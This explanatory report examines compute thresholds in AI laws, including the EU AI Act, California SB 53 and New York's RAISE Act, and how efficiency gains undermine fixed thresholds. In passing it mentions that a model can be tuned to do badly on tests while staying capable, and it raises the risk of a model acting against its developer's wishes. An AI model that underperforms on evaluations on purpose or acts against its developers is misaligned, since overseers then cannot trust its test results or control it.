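# Static and Ratcheting Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

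## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty or faces a prohibition. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government, California, New York and South Korea have put compute thresholds into law or regulation, most often 10^26 operations.

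Lawmakers use compute thresholds to identify the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable. That assumption is fairly reliable at any given time but becomes less so over time, because developers keep building larger models and finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

### FLOP and orders of magnitude

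The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The American texts also count integer operations, but this makes little difference today because most AI training runs on floating-point arithmetic. In this report, FLOP refers to a total number of operations. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, and people often confuse the two.

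*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates how chip speed relates to total compute with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand A100s a year. In the same time, a run of 10^26 would need ten thousand chips and a run of 10^23 only ten. Real chips spend much of their time below peak speed, so the true numbers of chips are larger. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the compute by ten, or one order of magnitude. A small laboratory can afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, but a run of 10^26 requires a very large company's budget.

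OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is a little above the lowest threshold in the laws below. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article, attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. That is nearly four times the European Union's main threshold but well below the American one. The same article puts models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in a similar range, though their developers have not published exact figures.

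These thresholds are fixed, while training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold every twenty months.

### Why more compute tends to give a more capable model

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and gradually adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. A language model typically predicts the next fragment of a text. Adding parameters increases the number of operations each adjustment requires, and adding data increases the number of adjustments. The total number of operations therefore reflects both and is a rough measure of the scale of training.

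Researchers score the predictions by their loss, which falls as the predictions get closer to the real data. Across many experiments, they have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. These patterns, called scaling laws, usually follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same proportion. This is one reason to think about compute in orders of magnitude, since doubling it lowers the loss only a little.

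The second link runs from lower loss to better performance on tasks such as writing code or answering chemistry questions. Loss and performance tend to improve together, but this link is looser than the first because a given loss does not determine what a model can do. Heim and Koessler give two reasons for the third link, from capability to risk. Many capabilities can be used for harm as readily as for good (finding flaws in software is the standard example), and people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but they value it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

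All of this holds for a given training method, but methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and better model designs and training procedures both raise it. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a level of performance that required 10^25 FLOP at the start would require about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The scaling law would still hold, because more compute would still produce a better model. But the same amount of compute would produce a better model each year, so a fixed threshold in FLOP would mark a different level of capability each year.

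### The laws and their numbers

The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Law | Number | What follows above it | Kind of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures, ownership of the model and results of safety tests to the government | Notify; report tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
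| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Notify; test and report | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Document and publish | In use, but not legally binding |
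| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Licence needed to export the weights of closed models | Prohibition without a licence | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish and report | In force since 1 January 2026 |
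| South Korea's AI Basic Act, with its enforcement decree | 10^26 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life | Assess and report | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Publish and report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's order, the earliest of these, set several thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). The general threshold for models was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialised biology model can be hazardous at a far smaller size than a chatbot. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in a single datacentre with fast networking, had to report it. Such a cluster at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in under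 twelve days. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. Both model thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary defined better technical conditions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order too soon for this to matter much.

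The European Union has two compute thresholds with different legal force. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the threshold unchanged. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

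The lower number, 10^23, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and is used to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it corresponds to the compute typical for a model of one billion parameters and a large dataset. A model may still qualify as general-purpose below this number, or fail to qualify above it if it lacks generality. The choice of number was evidently a matter of judgement, since the Commission raised it tenfold before anyone had to comply with it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows 10^22 in a working paper and 10^23 in the final version.

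Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines for noncompliance, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* just before the change. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

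California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, takes its threshold of 10^26 operations from the revoked federal order. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) using more than that amount of compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duty, which is to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

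Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that New York was still considering its own law when California acted. New York has since finalized the RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois has a related measure, SB 315. South Korea's legislature left the threshold to an enforcement decree, which is easier to change than a statute.

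### Notifying, testing, prohibiting

How strict these laws are depends on what happens to developers who exceed the compute threshold, as well as on where the threshold is set. The European threshold is ten times lower than the Californian one, but that alone does not make it ten times stricter.

A duty to notify is a light burden. The developer sends the regulator some information, and someone there has to read it. If the threshold is too low, it creates unnecessary paperwork, but the regulator still learns something about who is training what. Most of the federal order worked this way. Under the European rule, developers must notify within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so it can become known before training begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific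 Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose to set that moment at the point where the developer commits the resources for the main run.

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. An open-source developer above the threshold also loses the exemptions from documentation duties that it would have below it. These duties require specialists and continue after release. California requires less. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause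 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and report critical incidents within 15 days. A firm that handles those risks poorly could apparently meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

A ban would be the most severe consequence of crossing a threshold, but no law in the table forbids training a model above one. The AI Diffusion Framework came closest, since a developer without a licence could not send the weights of a covered model abroad. (Weights are the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) The EU bans some AI practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, such as social scoring, but none of them is defined by training compute.

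The European rule limits the effect of a mistaken classification by letting providers rebut its presumption. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations may argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. A provider covered by mistake therefore has the extra duties until the Commission decides. California's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent provision and includes every foundation model above 10^26 operations.

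Heim and Koessler would use compute mainly as an initial filter, an inexpensive way to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what safeguards they need. On this view, a threshold can be somewhat too low as long as it triggers notification and scrutiny. They also accept precautionary safeguards at a compute threshold, provided the regulator can remove them later. If the same threshold triggered a prohibition, every model caught by mistake would be a real loss, and the case for a low threshold would be much weaker.

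### Static, ratcheting and frontier-relative thresholds

Every threshold in the table is static, meaning it stays the same until someone changes it. Several of the laws allow or require an official to propose or make a change.

In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed to have developed at a fraction of the usual cost, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier commented on the threshold for Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He concluded that the threshold should be adjusted over time, but did not say in which direction. Too many models above the threshold would be a reason to raise it, while capable models falling below it would be a reason to lower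 it.

California's legislators also found, in the text of SB 53, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

A ratcheting threshold falls over time so that it still covers capable models as they come to need less compute. The regulator lowers it by formula or by repeated decision. If the threshold starts at $T_0$ and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, it should be $T_0/g^t$ after $t$ years. To avoid covering too many developers, a regulator can use a frontier-relative threshold, which is a fraction of the largest training run to date. This threshold rises with the frontier, so only developers fairly close to the frontier stay in scope.

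The two diverge very quickly. Suppose all three designs start at 10^25 FLOP and the largest training run uses 10^26, so the frontier-relative threshold is one tenth of the largest run. Suppose also that each year efficiency triples and the compute used in the largest runs quadruples.

| | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Ratcheting | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
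| Frontier-relative | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

After four years, the ratcheting threshold has fallen almost to the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so duties meant for a handful of giant companies would reach much smaller developers. The frontier-relative threshold has risen so far that a model trained with a hundred times today's European compute threshold would be exempt, however dangerous it was, because other models were bigger. The real rates are uncertain and may change, but the two thresholds diverge for any pair of rates above one.

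Keeping the threshold fixed avoids both extremes but solves neither problem. A static threshold covers more models every year, yet it misses some that are as capable as those it was written to cover. In this example, the largest training run after four years uses 2,560 times the threshold, and a growing number of developers behind the leader will have crossed it too. Over the same four years, the compute needed to match a model trained exactly at the threshold falls by a factor of 81, so a developer could build an equally capable model with about 1.2% of the compute that triggers the law.

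## Deciding what the threshold should track

Whether a threshold should rise, fall or stay the same depends on what the lawmaker wants it to do. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models must rise as those models use more compute. One meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability must fall as training becomes more efficient. One meant to spare small developers must change with the price of computing, which for now means rising slowly as computing gets cheaper.

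### GPT-4 and a model that matches it in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to outside estimates. Suppose a lawmaker had set a threshold that year at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, just low enough to cover GPT-4. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then (measured rates vary, but three is a convenient round figure). After three years, a developer could match GPT-4 with 1/27 of the compute, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. This 2026 model would fall below the threshold. Should its developer have the same duties that OpenAI would have had for GPT-4?

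A regulator who wants to see new abilities as they appear would learn little from the 2026 model, because people have been using and testing GPT-4 for three years. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would now be at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The 2026 model took less than 1/1,700 of that compute to train, so it would be exempt. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would also be exempt.

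A regulator who thinks GPT-4's abilities are dangerous in themselves should instead lower the threshold to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so that the 2026 model has the same duties GPT-4 had. The two models have the same abilities, and more people can now afford to train a model that has them.

This creates a problem with older models, because a threshold that suits the methods of 2026 is too low for those of 2023. A model trained in 2023 with 10^24 FLOP had a twentieth of GPT-4's compute and would have been much weaker, yet it would now be above the threshold. By 2027 the threshold would be about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, low enough to cover GPT-3, a model from 2020. To avoid this, the rule would have to account for each model's training date.

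If the aim is to spare small developers, a model's training cost matters more than its ability. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, at 2024 prices. Their figures cover only chip rental for the main run, at a low hourly rate, and not staff or experiments. They also cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On those figures, matching GPT-4 in 2026 would take roughly $270,000 of computing, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could pay. A threshold meant to exempt anyone who spends less on compute than GPT-4 required in 2023 would have risen to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and the 2026 model would be exempt.

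| Purpose | Threshold in 2023 | Threshold in 2026 | Model that matches GPT-4 with 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the most advanced models | 2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Exempt |
| Hold a fixed level of ability | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^23 | Covered |
| Spare small developers | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Exempt |

The last two purposes conflict because the developers a lawmaker wants to spare are increasingly able to build the models the lawmaker wants to cover. No single compute threshold can resolve this. A lawmaker who mainly cares about small firms can exempt them by revenue, as California does for its heaviest duty, and set the compute threshold on other grounds.

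The EU AI Act shows signs of all three purposes. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold should move with the frontier. But under the Act, the Commission must also amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". If the aim is to hold a level of ability, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes 10^25 operations affordable to more developers without making the resulting model any more dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to limit the burden. An official updating the threshold could therefore find support in the text for moving it either way.

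### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as an initial filter partly because a compute figure is available before training and is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less capable, but using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

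Under their rule, a cruder measure should trigger a lighter and more reversible duty. They compare a compute filter with the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does the expensive assessment only if so.

Heim and Koessler expect regulators to move the threshold up or down over time. The main reason to lower it is gains in efficiency. The main reason to raise it is that some models regulators cover out of caution may turn out to be harmless. Cheaper computing is another reason to raise it, although they point out that a regulator who does so for this reason accepts more risk. Changes in the number of malicious actors, or in how well society can cope with attacks and failures, could justify moving it in either direction.

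Heim and Koessler also count efficiency as a possible reason to raise the threshold, because more efficient methods let more developers reach a given capability and so could spread the regulatory burden to start-ups and academics. This argument is convincing only if the threshold falls. A more efficient method makes a given capability cheaper but does not change the price of 10^25 operations, so by itself it does not push small developers over a static threshold. However, a regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up with efficiency will cover many more of them.

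### Is compute too poor a proxy?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's own policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay and also recommends thresholds that adjust over time.

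Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. She attributes much of this to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model look things up in a database. She also argues that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities, so nobody can say how much compute it takes for a given danger to appear. She notes that none of the regulations came with a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

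Hooker's complaint about the unexplained numbers is fair, but her evidence about small models is weaker than it looks. Training compute depends on data as well as parameters, so a small model trained on a great deal of data can still use a lot of compute. Her comparisons are also mostly between newer and older models. They show that training has become more efficient, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that using more compute with the same methods tends to produce a weaker model. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's examples are therefore a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but a much weaker one against using compute to identify this year's leading models.

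Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and cite her on the point, but they argue that a first filter can be crude because better measures come after it. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

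The reply works only for mistakes where the filter picks out a harmless model, because testing can then show that the model is harmless and the regulator can lift the duties. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to test it, so the quality of the later tests makes no difference. Our 2026 model is an example. Missing it doesn't matter to a regulator who only wants to watch the frontier, but a regulator who wants the threshold to keep tracking GPT-4's level of ability needs to catch it. European law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first.

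Developments since 2024 have made such misses more likely. A model can now improve a good deal by doing more computation each time it answers a question, and none of that counts as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. However, the gains level off unless engineers work out how to use the extra computation, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, raise a similar concern about techniques such as distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They ask the EU's AI Office to reconsider its use of compute thresholds. (Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though the paper says they bear no responsibility for it.) Efficiency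 remains the most widely discussed structural threat to governance based on compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Hooker instead proposes ranking models by an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern the government, and scrutinising the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. This would catch a small model that performs unusually well for its compute. But a model that only matches GPT-4 would drop out of the top tenth once enough better models existed, however dangerous its capabilities. Her proposal is therefore a better way to monitor the leading models, but it does not set a fixed level of danger that triggers scrutiny. She also suggests it would produce a steady number of models to examine, but that number would grow with the total number of models.

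### Choosing the top 10 to 20 models

In their 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. They favour raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would exclude GPT-4, because the lower threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study does not represent the Commission's views.

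Their reasoning is partly about the regulator's workload, since each assessment takes skilled staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) likewise warns that the growing number of models above a static threshold could strain governments. They also argue that keeping the threshold at a fixed level of capability requires a good estimate of how fast efficiency is improving at the frontier, and that the experiments needed to get one are prohibitively expensive. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the recommendation implies raising the threshold regularly at about that rate.

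Erben and colleagues know that abilities first seen in the largest models will later appear in smaller ones. They would address this through other legal means and lower the threshold only as a "last resort", partly because a lower threshold would cover so many old models. They also describe two developments that would undermine their approach. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones using little compute, so that ability grew while compute did not. Efficiency might also start to improve faster than compute grows, in which case they think the threshold might have to come down.

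Lennart Heim is an author of this study, the earlier paper with Koessler, and the work on efficiency below, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

### How efficiency helps both small and large developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a lawmaker might care about both the leaders and the followers. They write a model's performance as

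$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $i$ is the money spent on compute, $f_h$ converts money into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. If either improves, two things follow.

- The access effect: a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance, so every developer can do better than before, including the largest.

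They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which described the same effects for training data.

In the GPT-4 example, the access effect is the fall in required compute from 2 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The performance effect is that a developer who still uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 gets a model that would have taken 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. Frontier developers gain even more because they have also increased their compute.

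Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first and that smaller ones will reach it later. A threshold that rises with the frontier is well placed to cover the first developers but will, by design, miss the smaller ones that follow. Pilz and colleagues also allow for two exceptions. First, some specialised models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and similar tools might help someone develop a biological weapon. Second, where performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop pulling ahead and everyone else catches up.

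### Whether defences arrive before the ability spreads

The case for letting the threshold rise is strongest if society can adapt in the meantime. For example, a large developer might find that its model can break into computer systems, and the government and the companies at risk could strengthen their defences once they learn of it. By the time a small developer could train an equally capable model, the attacks would no longer work, and a legal trigger at the old level would add paperwork without reducing risk. Erben and colleagues list this kind of adaptation among the reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler conclude, more cautiously, that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

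How much time is there? Pilz and colleagues call the interval between discovery and spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the critical period. Suppose a smaller developer has $1/k$ of the leader's budget and the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of $c$ each year. If the smaller budget stays constant and both have access to the same methods, the smaller developer arrives after

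$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln c}$$

years. Efficiency that triples each year, combined with the hardware trend above, makes $c$ about 4.2. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget then arrives after about 1.6 years, and one with a hundredth after 3.2. The wait will be longer if the leaders keep their methods secret, as they increasingly do. If a leader publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, there is no wait at all.

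The time smaller developers take to catch up also runs from when the ability first exists, even if no one has noticed it. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may overlook a dangerous ability until the model is in wide use. If it takes a year to find, the developer with a tenth of the budget is by then only about seven months from having it too.

Even with enough time, someone has to build defences that work. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can search for flaws and help fix them before weaker models exploit them. But large developers may not build such tools unless governments pay for them, and the tools may need access to sensitive networks. The prospects look much worse in biology, where a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Adaptation may then have to rely on controls on laboratory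 equipment and synthetic DNA orders, which protect people even when knowledge of how to make such agents is widely available. If the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, a stronger model of the same kind may not help, because it could have the same fault.

The adaptation argument gives a regulator a reason to stop regulating for a particular danger once there is evidence that the defences against it work. It does not justify assuming that every old level of ability becomes safe after a few years. GPT-4 is also a poor test of the argument. If a model at that level could never have helped anyone build a biological weapon, the 2026 model needs no trigger for that danger, but that is because the original threshold was lower than necessary rather than because society has adapted. A lawmaker who wants the threshold to track a fixed level of danger should start from a level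 of ability at which there is evidence of danger, not from whichever model was largest when the law was written.

The evidence may well differ between dangers. A regulator might be satisfied with the defences against hacking but still worry about biology, and a general-purpose model has only one training-compute figure for both. To drop the trigger for one danger and keep it for the other, the regulator would need either a separate threshold for biological models, like the one in President Biden's order, or a test of the dangerous ability.

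## Counting training compute

Training compute is always an estimate, so whether a model is judged to exceed a threshold depends on how the developer measures compute and which activities count. Measurement errors are usually small compared with the factors of ten between legal thresholds, but disagreements about what to count can matter much more.

### Measuring from the chips or from the model

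The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The hardware method is

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of a chip in FLOP/s, and $U$ the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For language models, utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips have to wait for data to arrive and for earlier calculations to finish.

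The parameter method needs no information about chips. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a fragment of text), it is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

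Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model mentioned earlier, is one of the few large models for which outsiders can do both sums. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter method gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

Meta also reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of roughly 40%. The hardware method then gives

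$$(3.08 \times 10^{7}) \times 3600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25}.$$

The second answer is about 16% higher. If Meta hadn't published its utilisation, the uncertainty would be much larger. An assumed utilisation of 20% would give 2.2 × 10^25, and 60% would give 6.6 × 10^25. Even so, all these figures are above the European threshold and below the American one.

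Across 23 models whose developers published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and compare their geometric mean with the threshold. Their annex recommends a harmonic mean instead, but for two estimates that far apart the choice changes the result by little more than 1%. The Commission lets developers use either method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, an error of 40% equals about three months of growth, so it matters for hardly any models except those close to the threshold.

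Larger errors come from bad inputs. In one example, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed model with one billion parameters, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The parameter method gives the same total only if the developer trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset among the Commission's other examples. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or spent much of their time on something other than ordinary training.

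Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula for training compute. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) built a model specialised in legal and tax work from Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion on each token. Counting all of them would overstate Qwen3.5-397B's training compute by a factor of about 23.

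Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, mainly because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But it gives only one total for everything the chips did, so a developer who is allowed to exclude some activities needs the parameter method, or separate machines, to subtract them.

### What goes into the total

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training is the long main run on a very large dataset, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning that another model or an earlier version of the same one generated it.

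The EU AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission concludes that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it asks only for compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters, so the same model can have a different total for each threshold.

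Erben and colleagues propose counting compute by default if it directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it changes those parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Joint Research Centre, which published the study, says it is part of a wider project that informed the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines mostly match the proposed rule but differ on synthetic data.

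| Compute spent on | Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Counts | Excluded if the data could train other models |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if the data could train other models |
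| Training the larger model used in distillation | Excluded | Excluded |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Excluded |

Whether data depends on the model's current state affects which compute should count toward training. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Both amounts belong in the total because the games were useful only insofar as they matched what the system could do at the time.

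The same issue now arises with language models. Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length to a problem and is then trained on the best one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the ten answers take about 20 operations per parameter for each token of the chosen answer. Training on that answer adds six, for a total of about 26, but the usual formula would count only the six from training.

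Erben and colleagues argue that a company that generates its own ordinary synthetic data should not have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. They also point out that auditors often can't tell which model wrote a dataset. Both arguments are reasonable, but the recital names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly leave it out. The Commission excludes public datasets because developers may be unable to tell which of the text they collect is synthetic.

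Discarded runs are easier to exclude. A failed experiment may teach the engineers something, but none of its compute is used to train the final model. Including it would also make the total depend on how many mistakes a company made.

Distillation is the hardest case. The total for the small "student" model does not include the compute that trained the larger "teacher". If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP and the student 10^24, the student's total stays near 10^24 even if it has learned much of what the teacher can do. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data would add something. Adding all of the teacher's training compute would be worse, because any small model trained on a few outputs from a frontier model would then be over the threshold. Nobody has a reliable way to work out what fraction of it would be fair to count.

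### Modified models and the American laws

A similar problem arises when a firm modifies someone else's model. If the firm had to take full responsibility for the original training run, minor changes to a large model could make it a frontier developer. The European Commission therefore treats the firm as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

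If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 100 times lower, if it does not. The modification behind Thomson's larger model used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between the two.

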